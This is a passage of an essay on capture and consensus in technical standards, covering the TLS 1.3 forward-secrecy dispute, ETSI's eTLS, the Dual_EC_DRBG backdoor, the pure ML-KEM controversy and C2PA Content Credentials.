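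The IETF is now working on a comparable signal for artificial intelligence. Its AI Preferences working group, formed in early 2025, is defining a vocabulary for publishers to state whether others may use their content for purposes such as training AI models. A second document covers how to attach that statement, either in a line sent with each page or in robots.txt, the file in which websites give instructions to automated crawlers. The group's charter excludes technical enforcement. Participants have argued over how to distinguish training, search and other uses, much as the Do Not Track group argued over tracking. They missed their original deadline of August 2025, and both documents were still drafts at the end of that year. The signal may have some legal support in Europe, where a 2019 copyright directive allows companies to mine online text and data unless the rights holder has reserved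 that right in an appropriate way, such as by machine-readable means. An agreed vocabulary would make it harder for an AI developer to claim that it did not understand the reservation.

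## TLS 1.3 and the dispute over reading encrypted traffic

A website could ignore a Do Not Track signal, and the user had no way of finding out. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic, depends less on good faith, because a browser and a server can't connect unless both carry out its steps. When the IETF wrote version 1.3 of TLS, it removed an older way of agreeing on keys that banks and other large companies relied on to read traffic inside their own data centres. The companies asked the IETF to restore it, then spent a year and a half trying to get a substitute into the standard, and failed. The IETF changed the text more to accommodate faulty network equipment than to accommodate the companies, though only in parts that don't affect secrecy.

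### What a stolen key reveals

TLS is meant to let only the two ends of a connection see the data, even if an attacker controls the whole network between them, according to the current revision of the standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026). A connection begins with a *handshake*, in which the client (usually a browser) and the server agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity. To do this, the server uses a private key, which it often keeps for a year or more, and a certificate containing the matching public key.

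Up to TLS 1.2, a client and server could agree on keys by *static RSA*. The client generates a random secret, encrypts it with the public key from the server's certificate and sends it. Only the server's private key can decrypt the secret, and both sides then derive the session keys from it. Someone who records the traffic and steals the private key years later can therefore decrypt the secret, derive the session keys and read the whole session. They can do the same with every other recorded session that relied on that private key.

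*Ephemeral Diffie-Hellman* avoids this. The two sides use a prime number p and a base g, both public:

1. The client picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p.
2. The server picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p.
3. Each side raises the value it received to the power of its own secret. Both arrive at gᵃᵇ mod p.
4. Both derive the session's keys from that number, and afterwards discard a and b.

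With p = 29, g = 2, a = 5 and b = 8, the client sends 3, the server sends 24, and both arrive at 7. Real systems use enormous numbers or elliptic curves, so nobody can feasibly work out the secrets from the exchanged values. The server signs the exchange with its certificate key, but that key never encrypts the shared secret. Someone who steals the key can impersonate the server from then on, but *forward secrecy* means they cannot decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

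TLS 1.2 supported both methods, so forward secrecy was optional. TLS 1.3 dropped static RSA and the form of Diffie-Hellman in which the server's value was fixed, so every remaining public-key method, Rescorla writes, provides forward secrecy. The committee turned an option into a requirement, whereas standardization usually flattens a safety concept. A session still lacks forward secrecy if a returning client reuses a key from its last visit and skips the Diffie-Hellman step.

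### The banks' request

In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy wrote to the TLS working group on behalf of BITS, the technology arm of an association that represented about 100 of the 150 largest American financial companies. He said that almost all of these companies used TLS inside their own networks and had invested heavily in equipment that decrypted it.

Andreasen explains in an Internet-Draft that a company can put a copy of its server's private key on a monitoring device, which can then decrypt the traffic that reaches it. With static RSA, the device can do this passively from a copy of the packets, as could a thief who stole the key.

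Banks decrypted their traffic to look for malware, intruders, fraud and leaks of customer data, and to trace faults. A single transaction may pass through firewalls, load balancers, web servers, application servers and a mainframe, with encryption between them, and engineers who cannot read the packets have to guess which machine failed. American law also requires these firms to keep readable records of what brokers and certain other employees write. When a sceptic suggested disciplining staff who evaded the controls, Kennedy (2016) replied that firing an employee would not produce the missing record, for which the firm would still be liable.

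Kennedy objected to each alternative. Monitoring software on every machine is much harder to keep running than one device on the network, and when the software is meant to supervise an employee, that employee controls the machine it runs on. Exporting the ephemeral keys of each session scales badly on busy servers, since nobody knows in advance which session will matter. Proxies that decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic at each monitoring point add delay and another possible point of failure. Kennedy asked the group to delay its last call for comments until it had added a workable solution to the standard.

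The cryptographer Kenny Paterson (2016) answered "no", because the group was trying to build a more secure internet. He added that the draft was in its fifteenth version and that static RSA had been removed about a dozen versions earlier. It was fair to complain that the banks had objected late, since anyone may join an IETF mailing list and they had not, but that does not answer a technical objection. The working group later heard the operators at three meetings, beginning in November 2016 with Fenter and Witty's (2016) presentation, *TLS Visibility Inside the Data Center*.

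### Two drafts and two hums

A possible compromise came up on the day of Kennedy's letter. In *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3*, the cryptographer Krawczyk (2016) pointed out that a server could use the same Diffie-Hellman secret for every connection. Anyone with a copy of that secret could then decrypt the sessions, much as with an RSA key. In the same message, Krawczyk wondered whether it was wise to put "surveillance-friendly ideas" in people's minds.

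Green, Droms and colleagues (2017) turned the suggestion into a draft, *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3*. The draft's method didn't change the messages that client and server exchange, so it worked with any client.

| Key exchange | What the thief later obtains | Recorded sessions the thief can read |
|---|---|---|
| Static RSA | The certificate's private key | All that used that key |
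| Ephemeral Diffie-Hellman | The certificate's private key | None |
| Static Diffie-Hellman | The server's fixed secret b | All from the period in which the server used b |

Fenter, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of TLS 1.3 on Enterprise Network Operations*, presented the case for using a fixed key in Prague that July. They accepted that this "reduces forward secrecy" and proposed changing the key regularly to limit the damage. They saw the proposal as harm reduction, because companies that could not monitor TLS 1.3 might stay on TLS 1.2 or secretly send keys out through unused fields, where nobody would notice. A client can detect a fixed key, they argued, because the same public value keeps recurring. They also argued that the practice did not meet the IETF's definition of wiretapping, since the server knows about the monitoring and makes it possible.

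At the Prague meeting, the chairs asked the room to hum on whether to work on visibility in data centres. Housley (2017), who co-wrote the draft, reported an even split and wished the chairs had also asked about a version that required the client's agreement. *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2018) set out that version. Stephen Farrell, of Trinity College Dublin, objected to giving it any time at IETF 101, because the Prague hum had shown a clear lack of consensus. Salowey (2018), one of the chairs, replied in *TLS@IETF101 Agenda Posted* that there had been no consensus in Prague to stop discussing it either.

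The group took up the new draft in London on 19 March 2018. According to the minutes (IETF, 2018), one supporter said that the draft responded to the earlier concerns and protected privacy on the open internet. Opponents pointed out that the client would agree to share the key without knowing who received it. Ted Lemon warned that governments might require operators to hand over keys within their territory. Another participant asked what the point was if browsers did not want to implement it. Kathleen Moriarty tried to find a version limited to connections between servers in one data centre, but was told that some companies have clients outside it, such as payment terminals in shops. The final hum showed no consensus to adopt the draft.

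Two days later the chairs announced that the IETF had approved TLS 1.3, and it came out in August 2018 as RFC 8446, edited by Rescorla (2018), then at Mozilla. The order of events mattered because rough consensus favours whatever is already in the draft, and by the time the operators arrived the draft had no static RSA. They needed agreement to put it back, and the group was too divided to agree. If the group had still been debating the removal in 2016, the same split might have kept static RSA in the standard.

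Lemon thought the operators' case was more incomplete than wrong. In an exchange on the evening of the London meeting, Lemon wrote that nobody had analysed the whole system, so it was premature to weaken TLS on the grounds that the alternatives were too expensive (*the IETF participant choice*, 2018). The operators had described these costs in words and diagrams, and a measured comparison would have made their claim much harder to dismiss.

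### ETSI publishes its own variant

Seven months after the London hum, a second standards body, ETSI, published much the same idea. ETSI works mainly on telecommunications and is one of the three European standards organisations that the EU officially recognises. Its *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2018) defined "enterprise TLS", or eTLS. This follows the TLS 1.3 handshake, except that the server uses a fixed Diffie-Hellman key and its certificate carries a notice saying who may receive a copy of the key. ETSI suggested changing the key daily or weekly, so someone who stole a weekly key could read the traffic recorded that week.

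ETSI classed the scheme as one-sided, meaning that the server alone decides on monitoring and the client can only accept it or end the connection. In practice, an ordinary client never makes that choice, because it ignores the notice and connects as usual. An annex also allowed servers to omit the notice, which ETSI had added as a protection in place of forward secrecy, in "essential" circumstances. Popov (2018), in *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*, expected some operators to treat clients' refusal of such connections as an essential circumstance.

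Another problem is that someone who holds the fixed key can resume a session they have decrypted and pose as the client. A device that needs only to read traffic can therefore also act in a customer's name. This problem had already come up in discussion of the similar draft by Green and colleagues. Tony Arcieri, whom Belyavsky (2018) quoted on a cryptography mailing list, wrote that ETSI's variant did not seem to address it.

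ETSI presented the work as a service to its members. In a press release headed "created by industry, for industry", ETSI (2018) argued that the variant would save users from being forced back to older, less secure protocols. This argument is serious if a company would otherwise block TLS 1.3 at its gateway. Farrell (2018) wrote that ETSI was picking up proposals the IETF had rejected as insecure, and called it "easily open to capture". But capture, as Carpenter and Moss define it, requires a shift away from a stated public purpose. ETSI openly stated that it wrote standards to meet industry's needs, and this standard met them. Showing capture would require evidence from inside the committee, which Farrell's message does not contain.

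The IETF's response was mostly about the name. Its security directors had objected in 2017 to an earlier ETSI project with "TLS" in its title, and believed ETSI had promised not to use the name. When they wrote again in December 2018, they accepted that unmodified clients could connect to eTLS servers, but argued that a fixed key broke the assumptions behind TLS 1.3 and made this a different protocol (IETF, 2018). ETSI (2019) defended its use cases, contrasting them with the IETF's pursuit of "end-to-end traffic invisibility", and agreed to rename the variant Enterprise Transport Security, but kept the design. A public catalogue of software flaws soon listed the protocol itself as a medium-severity vulnerability because it "does not provide per-session forward secrecy" (Intruder, *CVE-2019-9191*, 2019).

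The IETF had little else to complain about, because its own standard also allowed reused keys. RFC 8446 called for servers to use a fresh Diffie-Hellman value for each connection but let them reuse one. Rescorla's 2026 revision states that clients and servers MUST NOT reuse a value, but that the receiving side MUST tolerate reuse, since the old text permitted it and rejecting it would break connections. A server with a fixed key therefore no longer conforms to TLS 1.3, but neither does a browser that refuses to connect to it.

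The operators also pursued other options. NIST, the American standards agency, had joined the Prague presentation with plans for a demonstration project, and in September 2025 it published the result as *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Newhouse, 2025). The guide shows, with working examples, how a company can monitor TLS 1.3 traffic inside its own data centre without changes to the IETF's standard.

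### Equipment that dropped new connections

While this argument went on, the working group also faced the problem that a noticeable share of TLS 1.3 connections failed. The trouble began with version numbers. A client used to open by sending the highest version it supported, written as 3.3 for TLS 1.2, and a server that supported only older versions was supposed to reply with the highest of those. TLS 1.3 was to be 3.4. Sullivan's *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* reports that by 2016, scans showed over 3% of servers dropping the connection when a client offered 3.4.

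When TLS 1.2 came out, browser makers had worked around the same fault by having the browser retry failed connections with an older version. This let an attacker fake a connection failure and push the browser down to SSL 3.0, a 1990s predecessor of TLS. In 2014 researchers published POODLE, an attack that exploited this. Browser makers had since removed the retry and did not want to bring it back.

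They fixed the servers' fault with a proposal from David Benjamin, an engineer at Google, but then had trouble with *middleboxes*, the devices that inspect traffic between client and server in offices and mobile networks. Many middlebox developers had assumed that fields unchanged for twenty years would never change. When Chrome and Firefox turned on TLS 1.3 for some users in February 2017, connections failed that had worked with TLS 1.2. In October 2017 Rescorla put the extra failures at about 3.4% for Chrome, 1.5% for Firefox and very few for Facebook, though each was measured in a different way on different users.

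| Share of connections that failed | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3, draft 18 | TLS 1.3 with the changes below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, early 2017 | 1.7% | 7.7% | |
| Firefox, early 2017 | 2.2% | 3.9% | |
| Chrome, later experiment | 1.4% | | 1.2% |
| Firefox, November to December 2017 | 1.58% | 2.91% | 1.63% |

The last row is the best evidence because every browser tried all three versions. Rescorla (2017), in *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment*, reports results from 160,809 copies of the Firefox test release, each of which tried to reach a Google server five times per version, in shuffled order. The gap between TLS 1.2 and the unmodified draft was far too large to be chance, but the gap between TLS 1.2 and the modified draft was not statistically significant. The posted counts for the unmodified draft add up to more browsers than took part, probably because of a copying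 error, but correcting it would move the rate only to about 2.95%. All the participants used an American English test release, so the rates elsewhere could well have been different.

The changes make a TLS 1.3 connection look like a TLS 1.2 one:

- The version number at the start of the client's message stays at 3.3 for good. The client lists the versions it really supports in a new extension, `supported_versions`, which older servers ignore.
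- A session identifier and an empty compression field return to the messages, although TLS 1.3 has no use for them.
- Either side can send a dummy ChangeCipherSpec message. In earlier versions it announced the switch to encryption, and in TLS 1.3 it does nothing.

The resulting handshake looks like a TLS 1.2 client resuming an earlier session, when the server sends no certificate for a middlebox to inspect. Adam Langley, another Google engineer, wrote on ImperialViolet (2018) that this disguise solved a huge number of the problems and that misbehaving proxies had delayed TLS 1.3 by more than a year.

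None of these fields contributes to the Diffie-Hellman secret, so someone who records a modified connection and later steals the certificate key still cannot read any of it. Rescorla called the changes "a bit annoying but basically superficial". The changes arguably helped security, since the alternative was to bring back the retry that had made POODLE possible. The working group supported them by a strong consensus in Singapore in November 2017, although it could not agree about monitoring, according to the minutes by Salz (2017), *Minutes IETF100*.

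Benjamin also proposed GREASE, a way to stop the problem from recurring. Browsers add random, meaningless values to the lists of ciphers, extensions and versions they send. A server that cannot handle unknown values then fails immediately, while its developers can still fix it, rather than years later when a new version arrives. GREASE works better on servers than on middleboxes, and it cannot catch everything. For example, some printers rejected TLS 1.3 because their software already used extension number 40 for something else. The drafts had assigned that number to the Diffie-Hellman values, and the final standard uses 51 instead.

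### Why forward secrecy held

The definition of forward secrecy leaves little room for negotiation. Anyone can check whether a proposed text would let someone who steals the long-term key read previously recorded traffic. The Do Not Track group spent years debating what counted as tracking, but in Prague even supporters of a fixed key conceded that it reduced forward secrecy. The TLS working group still had to argue about whether monitoring was worth the loss, which the definition could not settle, but no one could present the loss itself as a matter of interpretation.

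Formal analysis, in which cryptographers prove properties of a protocol mathematically or check a model of it by computer, made late changes harder to justify. Researchers had analyzed TLS 1.3 while the group was still drafting it. In London, Farrell asked what comparable analysis had been done on the visibility extension and was told there was none so far, though the extension's supporters agreed that it was needed. This was a good reason to delay the extension but a weaker reason to reject it permanently, because an analysis might have found no flaw other than that it let a third party read the traffic, which was its purpose.

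In 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, the IETF had also published RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, which commits its working groups to designing protocols that resist such monitoring where possible. Farrell was one of its two authors. The policy bears on the dispute because an intelligence service could use a copied key as easily as a bank could. But it also warns against making networks unmanageable, which the operators could fairly quote. There is little direct evidence of how much the policy influenced people at the meeting. The London minutes do not mention it, although Fenter (2018) thought it a common enough objection to answer under its own heading in a draft on the operators' needs.

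The browser makers mattered most in practice. They wanted TLS 1.3, they could deliver it to most of the world's web users in an ordinary update, and their engineers ran the experiments that saved it. A sceptic can argue that this fully explains the outcome. On this account, removing static RSA threatened data-centre monitoring at the banks but not at Google or Mozilla, and the more secure design won because the companies that controlled the software happened to favour it.

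Browser makers' interests help explain why the standard requires forward secrecy, which it probably could not have done if they had opposed it. But those interests explain the defeat of the London draft less well. The extension needed the client's consent, so a browser maker could have let the IETF publish it and then ignored it without harming itself. The most persistent opponent, Farrell, worked at a university, while Droms, who co-wrote the extension, listed Google as an employer. Browser makers could also have dealt with the middlebox problem more easily by restoring the insecure retry, but they accepted a long delay instead.

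The vendors' gain from the new rule would not amount to capture in any case, because the text moved towards its recorded purpose, a channel that only its two ends can read. Their support was probably necessary, and it required little of them, since the cost of the rule fell on the banks and other companies that had to rebuild their monitoring.

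## Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number standard shaped by an intelligence agency

The forward secrecy that the IETF made compulsory in TLS 1.3 depends on numbers that nobody can guess, which computers get from a *random number generator*. If an eavesdropper can predict the secrets a and b in a Diffie-Hellman exchange, the rest of the protocol gives no protection. NIST approved four generators in 2006. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the American government and also helps to secure the government's own. Whoever chose the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG could arrange to predict its output. The NSA's influence on Dual_EC_DRBG is probably the best documented case of capture in technical standards.

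### What a generator must guarantee

A random number generator collects a small amount of randomness from unpredictable physical events inside the computer, and an algorithm stretches this into as many numbers as the software needs. The algorithm follows fixed rules, so anyone who learns its internal state can calculate every later number. Some of the numbers become public. In a TLS handshake, for example, the server sends 28 random bytes unencrypted and draws its secret Diffie-Hellman number from the same generator. According to *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), the most important requirement is therefore that nobody can predict outputs from other outputs. The numbers should also be unbiased, unlike the rolls of a loaded die.

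### The points P and Q and the number d

Dual_EC_DRBG uses an *elliptic curve*, which here is a very large finite set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding a point P to itself s times gives sP. A computer does this quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from P and sP to s. The standard fixed two points, P and Q, for each curve it allowed. If x( ) stands for the first coordinate of a point, each step of the generator is

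rᵢ = x(sᵢQ) and sᵢ₊₁ = x(sᵢP)

With the smallest curve, the secret state sᵢ is a 256-bit number. The generator discards the top 16 bits of rᵢ and outputs the remaining 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

Suppose an eavesdropper knows a number d such that P = dQ, and sees one full block of output:

1. The eavesdropper tries all 2¹⁶ (65,536) values for the 16 missing bits. One of them gives the true r₁.
2. The curve's equation turns a first coordinate back into a point. For the right guess this is R = s₁Q, or its mirror image, which works equally well.
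3. Multiplying by d gives dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P.
4. The first coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the generator's next state.

The eavesdropper checks each candidate state against later traffic, keeps the one that fits, and can then calculate all the numbers that follow, including secret keys.

A number d such that P = dQ always exists on these curves, so the generator's security depends on nobody knowing it. Calculating d from P and Q is infeasible, but the person who creates the points can pick a secret number e, publish Q = eP, and obtain d as the inverse of e modulo the number of points on the curve. A designer can rule this out by deriving Q from a public string with a one-way function. Discarding many more bits of each output would also prevent the attack, because the eavesdropper would have too many values to try.

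### Three standards bodies

The design first appeared in a draft standard in 2003, at X9, a banking standards committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). John Kelsey of NIST, who worked on the draft, recalled in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that federal employees from NIST and the NSA did most of the work. Kostyuk and Landau argue in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (2022) that the NSA chose this route to avoid early scrutiny. Academic cryptographers examine the proposals NIST receives, but few universities pay for ANSI membership, and ISO admits only national standards bodies.

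In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved an ISO committee's draft on random numbers, which did not include Dual_EC_DRBG. The American national body objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement drawn from the X9 work, which already contained the NSA's P and Q. In 2005 ISO published a standard that included the generator. NIST wrote Special Publication 800-90 in parallel with the X9 text and issued it in June 2006, with two NIST employees as its only named authors.

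By then the committees had received several warnings. Don Johnson of the security company Entrust had presented the design at a NIST workshop, and in October 2004 Kelsey asked Johnson where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key (the number e above). Johnson added that one could generate Q without such a key, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and did not allow Johnson to discuss it publicly. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the attack to X9 in 2005. Two researchers at the Canadian company Certicom had already discovered it, and Certicom quietly applied for a patent covering the use of the back door and ways to avoid it.

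In 2006, academics in Norway and the Netherlands showed that the output was biased. The obvious fix, discarding more bits, would also have closed the back door, but the NSA told NIST that no fix was necessary.

The warning became widely known in August 2007, when Shumow and Ferguson presented the attack at a cryptography conference in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*. They said explicitly that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, Schneier (2007) told *Wired* readers not to use the generator. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and left the generator in the standard.

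### Why the committees kept the design

The NSA told X9 that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way and that it needed NIST validation for devices already using them. It suggested that others could generate their own. According to Kelsey, the committee did not see a real threat. The obvious solution was to give everyone new points of verifiable origin, but at least one vendor had already built a product with the old ones. X9 and NIST instead added a method for implementers to generate their own points safely. As far as Kelsey knew in 2013, nobody had ever done so.

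The committee had shifted responsibility for safe points to implementers, and NIST then discouraged them from accepting it. Special Publication 800-90 recommended the original points and required them for validation, so a company that followed the safe method could not get its version of the generator certified.

*Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) lists what went wrong. NIST relied on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves, the editing committee dismissed outside criticism, and record-keeping was poor. One committee member also championed the design and wanted existing implementations to comply with the standard. Network operators made the same backward-compatibility argument against TLS 1.3, but in the case of Dual_EC_DRBG the installed equipment belonged to the party that had chosen the constants.

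### What a certificate was worth

NIST runs a programme in which laboratories test cryptographic products against its standards, and over 50 validated products included Dual_EC_DRBG. The tests could show that a product calculated x(sQ) correctly from the approved Q, but not whether somebody knew d, so a product with a working back door could pass.

In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, Checkoway, Niederhagen and colleagues (2014) measured how easily this weakness could be exploited in four TLS libraries. They did not know d for the official points, so they replaced P and Q with points whose d they had chosen. They then attacked TLS connections and decrypted the traffic.

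| Library | What the attacker has to guess | Longest time to recover the state |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE (C version) | 16 bits | About 2 seconds |
| BSAFE (Java version) | 32 bits | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, several connections observed | 32 bits | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, one connection observed | About 34 bits | 3 hours |
| OpenSSL, after a repair | 16 bits, plus the extra input the library mixes in | From about 1 second to 83 minutes, or longer if more of the input is unknown |

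These times are for a small research cluster, and an intelligence agency could have done the work far faster. The times differ mostly because of how many random bytes each library exposes. A TLS server's public random value is 28 bytes long, two short of a full block, which raises the number of guesses from 2¹⁶ to 2³². An Internet-Draft that an NSA employee co-wrote in 2008 proposed longer public values, which would have removed this obstacle. The IETF never standardized the proposal, but BSAFE included it as an option.

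The validated version of OpenSSL needed a repair because a bug made its self-test fail whenever a user selected Dual_EC_DRBG, so its validation certificate did not guarantee that the generator ran.

### Disclosure and withdrawal

After 2007, most cryptographers thought the generator had been abandoned. Lange admitted in *Comments on NISTIR 7977* to taking the silence after the warning as a sign that NIST had dropped it. In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents from Edward Snowden about an NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and influence standards. *The New York Times* also reported that the agency had called its work on the standard "a challenge in finesse" in classified memos. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security, the maker of BSAFE, $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default.

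Within days of the first reports, NIST advised against using the generator and reopened the standard for comment. It proposed a version without Dual_EC_DRBG in April 2014 and finalized the revision in June 2015, according to *Dual EC DRBG*, a website on the affair. NIST also commissioned an outside review, which led to a report by its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). In the report, NIST staff conceded that they had asked whether they thought there was a back door, when they should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one. Edward Felten, one of the reviewers, concluded that NIST had acted in good faith but deferred to the NSA, and judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door.

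### Applying the test for capture

Carpenter and Moss's test refers to the public interest, which can be defined unusually precisely here. A generator's output must be unpredictable, and NIST's own requirements also ruled out bias. Dual_EC_DRBG's output was biased, and anyone who held d could predict it.

The text also moved away from this purpose. ISO abandoned a draft without the generator for one with it, and both X9 and NIST kept the suspect points after learning that they made a back door possible. In NIST's 2006 version, software could mix fresh input into the state at each request, which often broke the link between one output and the next state. NIST's March 2007 revision moved the text further from its purpose by adding an update that restored the link. NIST said the change protected earlier numbers if someone stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler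 change would have done this without repairing the back door.

Most accusations of capture lack evidence of intent and effective action, but here there is a good deal of it. The NSA designed the generator, supplied its constants, blocked discussion of a safer way to choose them and argued for leaving the text alone. The Snowden documents show the motive. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, said in 2014 that the NSA wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. This innocent account could explain why the agency asked for validation, but it is hard to reconcile with a payment to make the generator the default in a commercial product.

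The claim that the NSA has d is still an inference, because nobody outside the agency has published d and the agency has not admitted to having it. The case comfortably passes the test without that proof. The public was better off without Dual_EC_DRBG, so including it was strong capture. The publication as a whole was only weakly captured, because its other three generators were useful and NIST could keep them.

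The back door may also have served another government. Kostyuk and Landau cite a Bloomberg report that in 2012 hackers linked to China altered the generator's constants in Juniper's network equipment, which let somebody else read the traffic.

### What NIST changed

NIST finished revising its procedures in March 2016. It now names the NSA wherever the agency has helped write a standard, whereas Special Publication 800-90 had mentioned the NSA only in its acknowledgements. NIST also takes submissions in writing, requires public review of algorithms the NSA has developed, and has committed to responding publicly to public comments. According to Kostyuk and Landau, NIST had four cryptographers when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG and more than three times as many by 2019. They credit the reforms with helping NIST remain the main international source of cryptographic standards.

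NIST still consults the NSA, as American law requires. Kelsey thought the procedural changes were "mostly" insufficient to stop another such attack, and put more hope in independent expertise and a change of culture. This seems right, since NIST learned of both flaws through its earlier procedures before it published the standard.

### Post-quantum encryption without a second layer

Suspicion of the NSA returned to the IETF in 2025. A large quantum computer could break Diffie-Hellman, so engineers are adding ML-KEM, a key-agreement method that should resist such an attack. NIST standardised ML-KEM after about a decade of public work. The usual *hybrid* design runs it alongside elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman and derives the session key from both, so an attacker has to break both. The IETF's steering group (IESG) approved this design as a Proposed Standard. The dispute concerns a separate draft,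 *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), which specifies ML-KEM alone.

The TLS working group's chairs asked in April 2025 whether to adopt the draft and declared consensus two weeks later. Deirdre Connolly, the draft's author, is the group's third chair but did not make that decision. Daniel Bernstein, a co-author of *Dual EC*, disputed the declaration in *Complaint to ADs regarding a declaration of consensus* (2025) and took the matter to the steering group in *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus* (2026). He alleges that the NSA is trying to buy the IETF's endorsement of weakened cryptography and that IETF managers invented a consensus to help the agency.

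The technical objection does not depend on this allegation. People have broken many systems that cryptographers had studied at length. If someone breaks ML-KEM, the second layer still protects the traffic against ordinary computers. According to Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, that layer adds 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing time. Bernstein (2026) counted 22 people who objected during a last call in February 2026.

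Supporters answer that the draft does not tell anyone to drop the second layer. Dukhovni (2026), replying to Lee, pointed out that the draft is informational, that the official registry will mark the option as not recommended, and that people who choose ML-KEM alone need a stable description of how to use it. Another supporter, writing as dapon.crypto, was NIST's specialist in this type of cryptography while NIST was standardising ML-KEM. A reviewer brought in at the steering group's request agreed with the chairs that the adoption call had shown rough consensus.

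The objectors have shown that opposition was substantial and persistent. That does not settle whether the chairs were wrong, because under Resnick's account of rough consensus, chairs must judge whether the group has answered an objection, not how many people raised it. The allegation of capture is supported by much less evidence than the one about Dual_EC_DRBG. There is no publicly known counterpart to Johnson's email or the Snowden documents, and a backdoor is not needed to explain why some buyers want ML-KEM alone, since *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026) notes that some procurement rules require such an option.

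Still, the objectors have reason to distrust the argument that nobody has to use it. NIST also listed Dual_EC_DRBG as only one of four options, but it became a default in BSAFE. A purchasing department can cite a published RFC, whatever the registry recommends.

The working group held three last calls on the draft, and the IESG then invited comments from the whole IETF until 13 August (*Last Call*, 2026). By 12 October 2026, despite the appeals, Connolly's eleventh revision had reached the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication, still as an informational document.

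## Content Credentials: from authentic media to signed records of origin

Content Credentials apply the same kind of digital signature to photographs, videos, sound recordings and documents that TLS uses to show a browser which server it has connected to. The signature can show who signed a file, but not whether its content is true, just as a TLS certificate doesn't show whether a web page's content is true.

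The original concern was that synthetic or altered media would deceive people. One person with an AI image generator can now make convincing pictures of events that never happened. Someone who sees such a picture wants to know whether the event took place. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the specification for Content Credentials, which answer the narrower question of who or what signed a statement about the file's history and whether anyone has changed the file or the statement since.

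Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo verification company Truepic founded C2PA in 2021. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it drew on Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and on Project Origin, which the BBC and Microsoft ran. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Sony joined later. TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

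### How a file gets a signed record

The specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, uses the example of a camera that signs its own photographs:

1. The camera writes *assertions*, which are labelled statements about the file, such as the camera's model and the place where it took the picture.
2. It calculates a *hash* of the image, a short string that changes if anyone alters the data. It stores the hash as another assertion, which C2PA calls a *hard binding*.
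3. It lists all the assertions in a *claim*, with a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with a private key.
5. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a *manifest* and embeds this in the file. "Content Credential" is the public name for a manifest.

One of the assertions contains a hash of the image data. The claim contains a hash of every assertion, and the camera signs the claim. If a forger changes a pixel, the image no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If the forger corrects that hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and a new claim needs a new signature, which requires the private key.

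A viewer's software, called a *validator*, recalculates the hashes and checks the signature against the public key in the signer's certificate. It then checks whether the certificate comes from an authority on a *trust list*. C2PA keeps its own list of authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software. If every check succeeds, the manifest counts as "trusted". A manifest that fails only the trust list check can still be "valid".

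None of these checks can establish that an assertion is true or, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out, reveal events that nobody recorded. The signer also does not vouch for every assertion. A claim separates *created* assertions, which the signer makes, from *gathered* ones, which come from elsewhere and which C2PA explicitly does not attribute to the signer.

### One image, from generator to repost

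Suppose someone uses AI to make a picture of a collapsed bridge, brightens it in an editing program and posts it. A stranger then reposts a screenshot of it as news.

| Step | What happens to the record | What a viewer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The generator records that an AI model created the image, and signs | Which product signed the image, that AI made it, and that nobody has changed it since |
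| Editing | The editor keeps the first manifest as an "ingredient", lists its own changes and signs a new manifest | That the pixels match the editor's record, and that the editor checked the first manifest |
| Upload | The platform may read the manifest, but usually loses it when it re-encodes the image | Whatever the platform displays |
| Screenshot | The new file has no manifest | Nothing, unless the pixels contain a watermark |
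| Repost | The stranger adds a false caption, which no record covers | With a watermark, possibly the original record |

After the edit, a viewer cannot recheck the generator's manifest because the file no longer contains the original pixels. The viewer has to rely on the editor's note that the manifest was valid when the editor opened the image.

The screenshot has no manifest, but neither do most genuine photographs, so its absence doesn't suggest that AI made the picture. The stranger could also open the screenshot in an editor that supports Content Credentials and save it again. The editor would sign a new manifest, and a validator could report it as trusted even though the history now begins with an image of unknown origin. C2PA accepts such gaps in its introductory guide, on the grounds that people can still judge the file by its latest signer. People can notice the gap only by reading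 the full history, which a badge alone doesn't show.

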